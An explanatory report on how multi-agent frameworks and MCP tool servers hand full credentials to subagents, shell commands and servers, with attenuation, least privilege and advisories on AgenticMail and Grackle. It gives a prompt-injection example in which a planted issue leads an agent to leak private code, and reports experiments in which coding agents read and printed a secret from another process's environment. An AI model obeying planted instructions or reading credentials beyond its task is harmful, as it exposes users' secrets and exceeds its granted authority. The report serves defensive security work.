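# Why multi-agent frameworks and tool servers pass full credentials downstream

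## What it means to pass a credential on in full

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading files, running commands or sending messages, and other software carries them out. To act on an outside service, the agent needs a credential, a secret or token that a program presents to show that it may act. Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents, or reach the outside service through an intermediary program. The other agent or program needs authority to do its part, and it commonly receives the original credential with all its permissions. An agent whose only job is to read bug reports can then do everything the agent rewriting the code can do, because both act with the same credential.

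How much that matters depends on what the credential permits and on how the recipient comes to use it.

### Credentials and their scope

Most of the credentials that agents use are bearer credentials. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard for such tokens, defines a bearer token as one that any party holding it can use in any way that any other holder can. The holder does not have to prove control of a cryptographic key. A program attaches the token to its request, and the service carries out the request if the token is valid. The service cannot tell from the token alone whether the program using it was the first to receive it or got it third-hand.

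A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. Credentials differ in how finely their scope can be set, how long they last, and in whose name the holder acts.

An API key is a fixed string that a service issues for use with its API (application programming interface, the set of requests that programs can send to it). It usually stays valid until someone revokes it. According to an article on agent delegation published by O'Reilly, a key gives access to a service but carries no information about who is using it, for what purpose, or whether the current holder is the original one.

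A personal access token (PAT) is a bearer token that a user creates to let software act with some or all of the user's permissions. *Managing your personal access tokens*, from the software hosting service GitHub, describes two kinds. A classic token has broad scopes and reaches every repository (a project's store of code and its history) that its owner can reach. A fine-grained token covers the repositories of one user or organization, and its creator can restrict it further to selected repositories. A fine-grained token also has separate permissions for issues (bug reports and requests), code, and pull requests (proposed changes to the code), and most of these permissions offer a choice between read and write access. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens but says that some tasks, such as working across several organizations at once, still require a classic token.

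A service account belongs to software rather than a person. The software needs a credential, such as a key or a token, to use it. According to the O'Reilly article, when three agents share one service account, their actions look alike in the logs.

OAuth is the standard that lets a user grant an application a limited, revocable token instead of a password or key. The application gets the user's approval, exchanges it for an access token at an authorization server, and presents the token to the service that holds the data. The token has a scope and a duration; the sample token in Jones and Hardt's standard expires after 3,600 seconds. This is an improvement on a key that never expires, but anyone who holds an OAuth bearer token can use its full scope until the token expires or someone revokes it.

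### Agents, host applications and tool servers

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and hands the parts to other agents. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts or calls to do one of those parts. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) rank the parties by authority: the human user, the organization that deploys the agent, the orchestrator, the subagents, and the tools and services that carry out the operations. Authority starts with the human and, in a well-formed system, shrinks as it is passed down. They add that real delegation can branch and merge, so this order need not match how the programs connect.

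The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that connects AI applications to tools and data sources. Its *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles. The host is the application that the agent runs in, such as a code editor. A tool server is a program that offers tools, such as "read an issue" or "send a message", and calls other services to carry them out. It can run on the user's machine or elsewhere on the internet. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that communicates only with that server.

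In a tool call, the model produces a structured request, the host routes it through the right client, and the server turns it into a call to an API such as GitHub's. The server attaches a credential to that call. The API's response returns to the model along the same path.

The architecture's security boundaries separate servers from one another. A server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to see into other servers. These boundaries do not separate subagents, which the protocol does not define as a role. Several subagents inside one host can work through the same client and so, behind the server, through the same credential.

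### Copying, shared use and forwarding

"Giving an agent the key" can describe three different arrangements, which are easy to confuse.

Copying a credential gives the recipient the secret itself. An orchestrator might start a subagent as a new process, which might receive the key among its environment variables. These are named values attached to a running process, and programs started by that process normally receive copies of them. The recipient can then use the key with any program, keep it after the task ends, or send it elsewhere.

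In shared use, the token stays on the tool server. The subagent calls the server's tools, and the server uses the token to act on the subagent's behalf, so the subagent benefits from the token's access even though it may never see the token.

An intermediary forwards a token when it takes the one it received from its caller and presents it, unchanged, to the next service. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls this "token passthrough" when a tool server does it without checking that the token was meant for that server. It warns, among other things, that the server may be unable to tell its callers apart, that the next service's logs may attribute requests to the wrong party, and that a thief with a stolen token can extract data through the server.

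All three arrangements give the recipient the credential's full authority. The service at the far end receives the same string with the same scope, whichever agent prompted the request.

A server that agents share may offer fewer tools than its token would support, and an agent that cannot access the token itself is limited to those tools. According to the documentation for GitHub's own tool server, an operator can enable tools by name or switch on a read-only mode (GitHub, 2026). But these server settings leave the token's permissions unchanged, and every agent that uses the configured server gets the same list of tools.

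The Model Context Protocol (MCP) prohibits a tool server from forwarding a caller's token, but not from using a token of its own for every caller. *Authorization* (2026), part of the protocol, requires a tool server to accept only tokens meant for its own resources and not to pass on any others. It also makes authorization optional, and it tells developers of local servers that communicate through a process's standard input and output to take credentials from the environment instead. If a developer has put a GitHub token there, the server can use it for every agent that calls without forwarding anything, because the token did not come from the caller.

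### Attenuation, least privilege and the confused deputy

The alternative to passing a credential on in full is to attenuate it, which means deriving a new credential from it that permits less. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, treat attenuation as the defining constraint on delegated authority, since each hop must narrow the set of permitted actions. The O'Reilly article likewise calls for giving a subagent strictly fewer permissions than its parent, and it reports that almost no current tooling enforces this by default. Its author is developing a protocol to fill that gap, so this claim may warrant some skepticism. Attenuation techniques include token exchange, which swaps one token for another at an authorization server, and tokens that a holder can narrow unaided, but most API credentials give their holder no way to attenuate them.

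Least privilege is the principle that each component should hold only the permissions its task needs. Attenuation requires only that a subagent hold fewer permissions than its parent, so an attenuated credential can still violate least privilege. Suppose an orchestrator could give a subagent a copy of its token without the power to delete repositories. The token would be attenuated, but if the subagent only reads issues, it would still have far more permissions than it needs.

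Least privilege sometimes calls for passing on a narrower credential and sometimes for passing on none. In an example from the O'Reilly article, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent has a banking agent transfer the money. Only the banking agent needs authority over the account. The bookkeeping agent needs to confirm that the request came from an authorized payer, and the banking agent needs to confirm that it came from an authorized bookkeeper. The bookkeeping agent never holds a banking credential, so it has none to pass on.

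Excess permissions matter even in an agent with no harmful aims, mainly because it can become a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it for them. Suppose an outsider opens an issue in a company's public repository and writes in it that any agent reading the issue should fetch a file from a private repository and paste the contents into a public comment. The outsider cannot read the private repository, but the agent's token grants access to it. If the model follows the instruction, GitHub receives a valid request and returns the file, even though the outsider never had the token.

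Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection, the planting of instructions in content that a model will read, as a confused deputy problem. They distinguish authentication (establishing who is calling) from authorization (deciding whether the caller may do this particular thing). In the example, authentication worked, but nobody checked whether the person behind the request had any right to the file. MCP's security guidance uses "confused deputy" mainly for a narrower attack, in which someone exploits the consent a user has already given to a tool server acting as a go-between, but the broader sense is the one that matters for delegation. The damage in the example depends directly on scope, since an agent whose token could not read private code would have had none to paste.

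### A release team with two tokens

For example, a developer at a small software company might set up agents to prepare each release. An orchestrator assigns the work to three subagents. The issue reader summarizes the open issues. The code writer fixes bugs, runs commands on the developer's machine, and opens pull requests. The release poster announces the release on Slack, the company's messaging service. All four agents run in one host application, which connects to two tool servers, one for GitHub and one for Slack.

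The whole team shares two tokens. One is a classic GitHub token with the `repo` scope. The developer keeps it in an environment variable, as GitHub's documentation for the server suggests. The other is a Slack token with scopes for searching, reading and posting as the developer.

| Agent | Needs on GitHub | Needs on Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Nothing, if the subagents report back to it | Nothing |
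| Issue reader | Read issues in one repository | Nothing |
| Code writer | Write code and pull requests in one repository | Nothing |
| Release poster | Nothing, if the orchestrator supplies the text | Post messages |
| **What the tokens let all four do** | Everything in the `repo` scope, in every repository the developer can reach | Search and read private channels and direct messages; post as the developer |

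According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the broad `repo` scope lets an app read and write code in public and private repositories and manage collaborators, webhooks (automatic notifications to outside addresses), and an organization's projects and team memberships. It never lets the app do more than the user could already do, and deleting a repository takes a separate scope. But `repo` has no read-only version for code, according to GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps*. GitHub's documentation for its tool server lists `repo` as the required scope both for reading an issue and for opening a pull request. With classic scopes, the issue reader is therefore documented as needing the same permission as the code writer.

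Slack divides permissions more finely. Sending a message requires only the `chat:write` scope, while reading private channels, reading direct messages and searching each require separate scopes. A token issued only for the release poster could omit the scopes for reading and searching. It would still not confine the agent to the announcements channel, because the server's tool for sending messages works with any type of conversation.

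GitHub (2026) announced in January that its server detects the scopes of a classic token and hides the tools that the token cannot use. The server does not adjust the list to the agent's task, so the release poster, which has no need to use GitHub, still gets every tool that the `repo` scope supports.

The developer could limit access by using a fine-grained token for the one repository, with permission to read issues and to write code and pull requests. This would keep the agents out of the company's other private repositories, but the issue reader could still change the code, because a shared token needs the combined permissions of every agent that uses it. Restricting the issue reader to reading issues would require separate credentials or some check between the agents and the servers.

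Only the server's tools currently limit what each agent can do with the GitHub token. The token gives control over collaborators and webhooks whether or not the server has a tool for them, and an agent that obtained the token could call GitHub's API directly. The code writer runs commands on the machine where the token is stored in an environment variable.

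## How environment variables carry keys to subprocesses and subagents

By default, every shell command that the release team's code writer runs starts with its own copy of the developer's GitHub token. Whoever builds an agent has to write extra code to prevent this.

### From a file or a shell to the agent's process

The simplest way to supply a key is to type `export GITHUB_TOKEN=` followed by the key into a shell, the program that runs commands in a terminal. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, the reference for its coding agent Claude Code, a variable set this way lasts for that terminal session, and adding the line to the shell's profile file sets it in every session. From then on, every program the developer starts from a terminal has the key, including the agent, which also gets any keys the developer exported for unrelated projects.

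Many developers instead keep keys in a `.env` file, a text file in the project folder with one name and value per line. The agent program, or a launcher that starts it, reads the file and puts the values into the process's environment. This can keep one project's keys out of another project's programs, but once loaded, the values behave like exported ones. Dotenvx makes a launcher of this kind and offers a mode for Claude Code that replaces any secret in the printed output with a placeholder. Dotenvx's *Redact environment variable secrets in Claude Code* states that Claude still receives the real values, so a command can still use a key that is hidden in the output.

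Claude Code also accepts variables in its settings files and writes them into its process environment, replacing any values from the shell. One of these files, `.claude/settings.json`, belongs to the project and goes into source control, so a key placed there would reach everyone who works on it and stay in the repository's history.

Once the key is in the environment, programs find it by name. A company that offers an API usually also publishes a client library, which is ready-made code for sending requests to the API. If the developer does not supply a key, these libraries commonly look for one under a conventional variable name. Claude Code does this with `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`. If that variable is set, Claude Code uses the key instead of the user's paid subscription, even if the user has logged in. It asks the user to approve the key once in an interactive session, but uses it without asking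 in non-interactive mode. Amazon's cloud tools look for `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID` and `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`, and GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, looks for `GITHUB_TOKEN`.

When the code writer runs `gh` to open a pull request, the command works even though it doesn't contain the key. Someone reviewing the agent's prompts and code for the place where it hands over the key would not find one.

### What a child process receives

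When a parent process starts another process, the new one is called its child. On Linux and macOS, the system call that starts a new program takes a list of environment variables as an argument. The usual functions for running a command pass the parent's whole list unless the programmer supplies a different one, and Windows has the same default. The child can pass the list to its own children in the same way. If the code writer runs a build script, the script may start a package manager, which may run installation scripts written by strangers, and each of these programs receives the token.

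A child process has its own copy of the variable, so deleting it from the parent does not remove it from the child. According to Anthropic, even removing a variable from a Claude Code settings file does not clear it from the running session, and the change takes effect only at the next launch. Anthropic says that Claude Code's cloud sessions, which run on remote machines, copy the configured values once, at startup, and keep them even if someone later edits the configuration. The values are stored as ordinary variables that any command can read, and Anthropic advises users not to put API keys there because these cloud environments have no dedicated store for secrets. If a developer replaces a leaked token in the configuration, every process already running therefore still has the old one, and those copies remain usable until the token is revoked at the service.

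Whether a subagent gets its own copy of the environment variables depends on how the framework runs it. Some subagents are separate processes and inherit the environment like any other child process. Others are additional conversations with the model inside the same process. These agents share one environment, so a shell command gets the same variables whichever agent requested it. In either case, one session can involve many subagents. By default, Claude Code allows 20 to run at once in a session, and subagents can start their own, up to three layers below the main conversation.

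A framework that starts its agents as separate processes can choose which environment variables each one receives. Bernstein, an orchestrator that runs other companies' coding agents, gives each agent a basic set of variables plus the key variables that agent conventionally uses. Bernstein's *env isolation* lists them: Claude Code gets `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, Codex gets three OpenAI variables, and Aider, a coding agent that works with several model providers, gets keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure. Bernstein drops everything else, including database addresses and payment keys, unless the user adds it.

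The filter reduces the keys passed on, but it selects them by product rather than by task. If the issue reader and the code writer both ran on Claude Code, they would receive the same key with the same scope. Aider would receive keys for three providers even for a job that used only one.

### Who else can read the environment

A process can also get a key by reading another process's environment variables. On Linux, the file `/proc/<pid>/environ`, where `<pid>` is the process's ID number, contains the variables that process started with. Other processes of the same user can normally read this file, as can the machine's administrator, but other ordinary users cannot. An agent, its local tool servers and the commands it runs usually all run under the developer's account, so each can normally read the keys the others started with.

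A program's `environ` file can mislead someone who checks it to see where a key has gone. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ring-0 by Default*, based on their own experiments on coding agents, that the file is a snapshot from the moment the program started and omits any value the program assigns later. If an agent loads a key from a `.env` file after it starts, the key will be missing from the agent's own `environ` file but will appear in those of commands the agent starts afterwards.

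A key can also leak through printed output. The command `env` prints every environment variable, and a coding agent returns a command's output to the model. The key then reaches whichever company runs the model and enters the saved session record. Li and colleagues found that a web page fetched through the shell remained in the session record after the task in all 15 of their runs. A printed key would presumably remain there too.

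### The short list for local tool servers

A child process ordinarily inherits its parent's whole environment, but MCP's Python software kit passes on only part of it when a host application starts a local tool server. According to the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* reference, the kit copies only the variables on a short list of those considered safe to inherit, such as `HOME` (the user's home folder) and `PATH` (where to look for programs). It then adds the variables configured for that server, which replace any inherited variables with the same names.

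Software built on the MCP kit can inherit the same behavior. If the developer specifies no environment variables, LangChain, a widely used agent framework, passes only a subset of the current process's variables to a local server. The subset differs between operating systems, and LangChain refers to the MCP kit for the list.

For the release team, this would mean that the Slack and GitHub servers each received their own token, but not the other's token or the developer's cloud keys. A dishonest server that collected its own environment variables would get little beyond the credential meant for it. The developer gets this protection by default, which matters because few people would think to configure it.

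The list is a sensible default for what to hand over, but it does not restrict the token that the configuration names for a server, usually in a block labeled `env`. The server receives that token with its full scope. The list also does not stop a server from looking for other credentials. The server normally runs under the developer's account, so on Linux it can try to read the host's `environ` file, and it can use `HOME` to look for the credential files that programs such as `gh` and Amazon's command-line tools keep in the home folder.

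A developer can also override the default by copying the host's entire environment into the variables configured for a server, and the kit will pass them all on. Claude Code lets local servers inherit the user's shell environment. The setting `CLAUDE_CODE_MCP_ALLOWLIST_ENV` limits them to a safe baseline plus the variables configured for each server, but the user has to turn it on. By default, then, Claude Code would pass an exported GitHub token to the release team's Slack server. In any host, the kit's list covers only the tool servers started through the kit. Shell commands get whatever variables the coding agent passes them.

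### What coding agents pass to the commands they run

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a setting that controls which environment variables it passes to subprocesses. To avoid leaking secrets, OpenAI recommends starting with an empty environment or a trimmed core set, then adding the paths and keys the task needs. An example in OpenAI's *Config basics* passes only `PATH` and `HOME`. By default, however, Codex passes the full environment. The default was the core set until a code change labeled *feat* replaced it.

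The sample configuration in that change keeps a filter for variables with `KEY` or `TOKEN` in their names. Such a filter would catch `GITHUB_TOKEN` but miss `DATABASE_URL`, a common name for a database address that often includes the password.

Claude Code's equivalent is an optional setting called `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`. When it is on, Claude Code removes credentials from the environments of child processes that run shell commands, local tool servers, and hooks, which are scripts the user has set to run at certain points. It removes Anthropic and cloud provider keys, any other variable it recognizes as a credential, and credentials embedded in package registry addresses. The main Claude Code process keeps them for its own API calls. Anthropic says this reduces the risk that prompt injection exposes secrets.

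Removing the variables would achieve little on Linux if a command could read them back from the parent's `environ` file. When Claude Code removes them, it therefore also runs shell commands in a separate process namespace, where the host's processes are not visible. Commands can then no longer list or stop processes outside that namespace. A more serious problem for the release team is that `gh` would stop working from the shell, because it relies on one of the removed variables. That may be one reason the setting is off by default. In `claude-code-action`, which runs Claude Code on GitHub, Anthropic turns removal on automatically if the operator lets users without write access trigger the agent. A confused deputy is most likely in that situation, since strangers can put text in front of an agent that holds a token.

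Claude Code has a more selective option for commands that run in its sandbox, which limits file and network access. Anthropic's *settings reference* describes two modes for variables the user lists. In `deny` mode, Claude Code removes the variable from the command's environment. In `mask` mode, the command receives a placeholder, and a proxy outside the command inserts the real value into requests to hosts the user has approved.

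With masking, the code writer could still use `gh`, because the proxy would insert the token into its requests to GitHub. A malicious script in the same sandbox could copy the stand-in, but sending it elsewhere wouldn't reveal the token. The script would still share use of the token, because it could send its own requests to GitHub through the proxy, and those would carry the token's full authority.

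The setting has no built-in list of credentials, so it protects only the ones the user lists. A developer who lists `GITHUB_TOKEN` but forgets the Slack token leaves the Slack token unprotected. Masking also requires the proxy to decrypt web traffic, a feature that Anthropic labels experimental. Developers who run the agent in an unprivileged Docker container, a common form of isolation, have to use a weaker version of the Linux sandbox, which exposes information about the container's processes that the normal version hides.

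Subprocesses can inherit narrow credentials as well as broad ones. In some sessions, Claude Code gives its shell commands and hooks a token that shows a script belongs to the session when the script sends it a message. Each session exports its own token, never one inherited from a parent session. This token is passed down the same way as the GitHub token, but Anthropic designed it for one job, while the developer's token already had its scope when it went into the environment.

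### The *Ring-0 by Default* experiments

Li and colleagues set out to check how agents behave, since documentation shows only what a vendor intends. Their study, published in October 2026, treats a coding agent as a kind of operating system because it manages files, processes and network connections for several activities at once. The study's title refers to ring 0, the most privileged level at which a processor runs code. The researchers took 116 mechanisms from standard operating systems textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in agents' documentation and source code and in the research literature. Eleven mechanisms worked in essentially the same way in agents as in an operating system, while 65, most of them protections, had no counterpart.

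Agents reportedly lack credential isolation, among other protections. They are described as keeping credentials in environment variables and configuration files, with every tool subprocess, subagent and MCP server inheriting them.

The researchers reached most of their verdicts through their own analysis, but they tested 25 mechanisms in thirteen experiments on three command-line agents: Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Google's Gemini CLI 0.62.0. Each run began in a fresh container with no route to the internet. A relay connected all three agents to the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, and kept the real API key outside the container.

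The researchers used two main kinds of run. In scripted runs, a fixed script replaced the model and issued the agent's own tool calls, which shows whether the software blocks an action regardless of what a model would choose. In real-model runs, the model decided what to do, and the researchers repeated each test five times.

Experiment 13 tested whether a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. It could in the scripted runs under all three agents. The researchers then asked the real model to read a secret from such an environment. Experiment 12 included a test of whether a subagent could write a file outside the project folder when its parent could.

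| Agent | Scripted read of another process's variables | Real-model runs that printed the secret | Runs in which the subagent's write access matched its parent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Succeeded | 4 of 5 | 15 of 15 |
| Codex CLI | Succeeded | 5 of 5 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini CLI | Succeeded | 0 of 5 | 15 of 15 |

The scripted result is the strongest evidence because it does not depend on a model's choices. It also matters for MCP's short list of variables, because a tool server that receives only `HOME`, `PATH` and its own token could still read the other variables from a neighboring process if it runs as the same user and nothing else isolates it.

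The Gemini CLI result is less reassuring than it looks, because the agent read the secret before masking it in the output, and no code in Gemini CLI prevented the read. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model and not to the agent software, which is a slightly odd way to put it, since all three agents ran the same model. Their explanation for a similar difference in another experiment is more convincing: each agent gives the model different instructions and tools, which probably change how it behaves.

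Five runs are also very few. By the researchers' formula, five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57 percent, and zero in five with a rate as high as about 43 percent. The results support a difference between Codex CLI and Gemini CLI on this task, but they are too few to show whether Claude Code, with four successes, differs from Codex CLI, with five.

The conclusion that credential isolation is missing describes the products' default settings better than it describes what they can do. Claude Code has had a `sandbox.credentials` setting since version 2.1.191 or earlier, well before the version in the study, and it removes listed variables from sandboxed commands regardless of what the model does. The claim that every MCP server inherits the credentials is also too broad, given the Python kit's default, but it is accurate for a developer who has changed no settings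 in Claude Code.

The subagent test covered each agent in three permission modes: the default, one for edits, and one that bypasses the usual checks. Each of the nine combinations had five scripted runs. In all 45 runs, the subagent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could, so delegation neither added nor removed access.

The test shows that none of the three agents narrows a subagent's file access merely because the subagent has a smaller job. If an orchestrator can write anywhere on the developer's machine, an issue reader it starts can too, unless the developer configures it otherwise. Because the test was of file access, it does not show directly what happens to a GitHub token.

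## How tool servers are configured with long-lived tokens

A subagent usually reaches GitHub through a tool server, which gets its token from a configuration file. The developer writes an entry in that file once, and it applies to every agent in the host application.

### The configuration entry

For the release team, the entry for GitHub's server might look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
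    "github": {
      "command": "github-mcp-server",
      "args": ["stdio"],
      "env": {
        "GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN": "<token>"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

`command` names the program that the host application starts, and `args` holds its arguments. With `stdio`, the server exchanges messages with the host over standard input and output. The `env` block sets environment variables for the server, and the developer replaces the placeholder with a real token. Some host applications also accept a reference to an existing variable, which keeps the token out of the file.

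The entry has no field for the token's scope or expiry date. The developer set both on GitHub's website when creating the token, perhaps for another purpose. The configuration file stores the token as an ordinary string, like a port number or a logging level.

A server that listens at a web address needs a different configuration entry, because the host connects to it without starting it. The documentation for Grackle, an open-source program for running teams of coding agents, includes an example, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *@grackle-ai/mcp*. The entry contains the server's address and an `Authorization` header with an API key. The host sends that header with its requests, and the key gives full access to Grackle.

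### From start-up to a tool call

When the developer opens the host application, the application reads the file, starts `github-mcp-server` as a child process and puts the token in the server's environment. The server keeps the token for as long as it runs. The host requests a list of tools from the server and passes their descriptions to the model, without the token.

When the issue reader asks for issue 12, the server attaches its stored token to its call to GitHub. If the code writer then opens a pull request, the server uses the same token. The standard message doesn't identify which agent is making the request. A sample tool call in the protocol's current format, given in Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update*, contains the protocol version, the tool's name, its arguments, and the name and version of the client application. All four release agents run in one application, so their requests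 would carry the same client name. The application supplies that name itself, and the list of changes from the Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends including it but doesn't require it.

The issue reader never receives the token but can still act with it through the server's tools. If the server offers a tool for merging pull requests, the issue reader can merge one unless the host withholds that tool. Telling the issue reader in its prompt to only read issues would not stop it, because the server never receives the prompt.

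Giving the issue reader a separate connection would not necessarily shorten its list of tools, because under the July 2026 revision of the protocol, a server's list no longer varies between connections. The developer would need to give the issue reader a separate credential that the server recognizes, or run a second server with different settings.

### Keys in files and chat logs

A token in the `env` block is stored as plain text unless the developer uses a reference. In *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (April 2025), the security firm Trail of Bits describes long-term API keys stored this way, often in files that every account on the machine could read. The firm found examples in official servers for GitLab, Google Maps and the Postgres database, and in third-party tools.

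Trail of Bits reports that most servers took their key from a command-line argument or an environment variable, which the host often filled in from its configuration file. On macOS, Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, stored this file with permissions that let any user read it.

The other way was for the user to type the key into the chat and rely on the model to pass it to the right server. Superargs, a wrapper for servers that expect their settings at start-up, was built for this. With this method, the model does see the key, and so can anyone who can read the conversation. A malicious tool server could steal it from the chat history, according to Trail of Bits, and the host might also save it in a log. The firm found that Cursor and Windsurf, two code editors with built-in agents, kept conversation logs that any user could read.

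A community-built server for the design tool Figma exposed keys in both ways. It offered a tool for setting the user's Figma token, then saved the token to a file in the home folder. The function it used creates files that every account on the computer can read and, on some systems, change. An attacker who could change the file could replace the token with one for their own Figma account, and the victim might then save confidential designs to that account without noticing.

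Storing the key in plain text probably matters more than the file's permissions. On a laptop with one user, malware normally runs under that user's account and can read the file however strict its permissions are. On macOS, other users normally can't open the folder that contains Claude Desktop's file, whatever the file's own permissions. But backup software may copy the plain-text key to the cloud, and a flaw in any program that can read the user's files may reveal it. Trail of Bits recommends using the operating system's encrypted credential store rather than even a file that only its owner can read.

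The post gives examples but no counts, and it describes the software as of April 2025. Its storage advice addresses theft rather than delegation. If the developer moved the release team's token into the macOS keychain, the server would still load the whole token at start-up and use it for all four agents.

### What the protocol requires

The optional authorization rules in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) do little about the token in the `env` block, because under them, local servers should take credentials from the environment. This advice appears in an unofficial copy of an early MCP draft, in the July 28, 2026 revision, and in the later draft on the official MCP site.

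The advice makes sense for the connection it covers. The authorization rules govern how a client proves that it may use a server. A local server that communicates over standard input and output has one client, the program that started it, and both usually run under the same user's account. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, MCP's designers originally intended it for this arrangement, with a single application, such as Claude Desktop, talking to a local server.

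But the local server also connects to GitHub, and the advice does not cover the scope or lifetime of the token it uses there. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients and servers to store tokens securely and recommends short-lived access tokens to limit the damage from leaks. However, those provisions are part of the authorization rules, so the developer of a local server could reasonably conclude that they do not apply to the token in the `env` block.

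The rules for remote servers have become much stricter. The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from November 2024, had no authorization framework. A March 2025 revision added one based on OAuth 2.1, an updated version of the OAuth standard (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2025).

In June 2025, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) assigned user login and token issuance to a dedicated authorization server. MCP servers still had to check tokens, but no longer had to log users in or issue tokens themselves (Parecki, 2025). Clients also had to start naming the tool server they wanted a token for, so that a malicious server could not obtain tokens meant for another (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

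The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) adds a way for clients to request further permissions as they need them. The July 2026 revision requires clients to check which authorization server a response came from, if the response identifies it. It also forbids them to reuse one authorization server's client credentials with another.

Developers have adopted some parts of this faster than others. In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) described the June 2025 revision as more widely implemented than the November one. In an article on the current revision, WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, wrote that many implementations still omitted one of two older requirements, either that clients name the intended tool server or that servers check that a token was meant for them.

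### How a remote server authorizes a client

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) works through an example in which a user asks a desktop assistant to fetch a presentation from a company's file store, a remote MCP server that the assistant has never used before.

The assistant sends its request without a token. The file store rejects it and points to a document that lists the authorization servers it trusts. The assistant opens one of these in the user's browser, where the user logs in and approves the access. The assistant then receives a token whose audience, the server that is supposed to accept it, is the file store. It sends this token with every later request, and the file store checks the audience each time. If the assistant tries to delete a file with a token that only permits reading, the file store rejects the request and names the scope required for deletion,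 and the assistant has to request a new token.

A token issued by an authorization server is a large improvement on a key pasted into a configuration file. It can expire quickly and cover only what the assistant needs, and other MCP servers should reject it. A thief who stole the token from the assistant could still use it at the file store, but only until it expired.

The token can still be broader than a particular subagent needs. If the server's first refusal does not name a scope, the client requests every scope the server lists as supported. The Model Context Protocol's security guide justifies this on the grounds that general-purpose clients usually know too little about a service to choose among its scopes. The guide leaves it to the authorization server and the user to narrow the scopes.

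Scopes also accumulate. Under the Model Context Protocol, a client that needs another permission requests the new scope together with all those it requested before, so that it keeps the permissions it still needs. This is sensible for one agent, but the release team's subagents share one client for each server. If the developer switched to a remote GitHub server and the code writer obtained permission to write code, the client's new token would carry that permission for the issue reader's requests too. Over a long session, the token could grow to cover everything any agent on the team had needed.

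### The credential behind the server

A remote server often needs to call another service. For example, Dissanayaka's file store might keep its documents with a separate storage provider. MCP bans token passthrough, so the file store must not forward the assistant's token to that provider. Dissanayaka argues that passthrough would let someone replay the token from any server along the chain, and that the file store must obtain its own credential for the next connection.

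The ban keeps the client's token from being passed further than the user intended. Under the specification, a server may instead act as an OAuth client to the next service, using a separate access token issued by that service's authorization server. But the specification does not require this second token to be as narrow in scope as the first, to expire as soon, or to belong to the user who made the request.

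Suppose a company runs one remote GitHub tool server for all its developers. A host presents a token that permits only reading issues and expires in an hour. The server checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and meant for this server. It then calls GitHub with the company's own service account token, which can write to every repository and lasts for a year. The server has obeyed the ban on forwarding tokens because it did not pass on the host's token. But whether the host can change code in a repository now depends on the server's own checks. If a tool's developers forgot to check the incoming token's scope, GitHub would not catch the mistake, because it receives only the company's token.

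Dissanayaka writes that refusing passthrough means "authority never leaks sideways through the chain", but this is true only of the client's authority. Even with passthrough banned, the confused deputy problem remains in its broader sense: a caller can gain authority from the server when the server's credential permits more than the caller's and the server fails to check the difference.

Some teams appear to use broad credentials in this position. According to *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, teams first try a shared service account in the server's environment, then a long-lived token for each user, pasted into a configuration file, and then forwarding the session cookie that keeps the user logged in to a website. The passthrough ban targets shortcuts like the last one, but a server could use either of the first two without breaking it. The post is one writer's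 impression, though Trail of Bits also found long-lived keys in configuration files on users' machines.

The security company Tigera takes a similar view of the July 2026 revision in *MCP's Auth Hardening*. It considers the new rules worthwhile but limited to how a client authenticates to a server. Tigera says the specification still leaves agent identity, delegation and the authorization of individual requests, among other matters, to whoever runs the server.

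The July revision may even increase the number of keys that servers hold. It deprecates sampling, which lets a tool server ask the host to run a prompt through the host's model. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* explains that a server could use a model this way without having a key for one. The protocol's maintainers recommend that servers call a model provider's API directly, which normally requires a key. Sampling will keep working for at least twelve months after deprecation, but the maintainers advise against using it in new servers. The user of a local server that needs a model might then have to add a second long-lived key to the `env` block.

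### AgenticMail and Grackle

Two security advisories from 2026 describe servers that held a powerful key and did not control properly who could use it.

In the simpler case, according to GitLab's *GHSA-63gr-g7jc-v8rg* (2026), the tool server `@agenticmail/mcp` accepted requests without authentication when its operator ran it over HTTP. Some of its tools required a master key, and the server supplied its own. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could therefore use those tools without knowing the key.

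Grackle is the more instructive case because it did check its callers. Grackle's *Multi-Agent Orchestration* describes how an orchestrator can divide a task, start child agents through MCP tools and receive a notification when each one finishes. The agents' requests go first to Grackle's tool server and then to its main server, which carries them out.

Grackle gives each agent working on a task its own limited token. The token determines which tools the agent can use and is supposed to confine the agent to its own workspace, a group of related tasks. Unlike in the release team's setup, Grackle's tool server can tell one agent from another.

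The tool server reads Grackle's full API key from an environment variable or a file and uses it for every call to the main server. According to GitLab's *GHSA-f9ff-5x35-7gfw* (2026), published on July 2, the main server does not check which agent a call came from. Every restriction on an agent therefore depends on the code of the individual tools, and several of them lacked the necessary check. A malicious agent, or one manipulated by prompt injection, could interfere with other agents' tasks and sessions. The advisory rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10.

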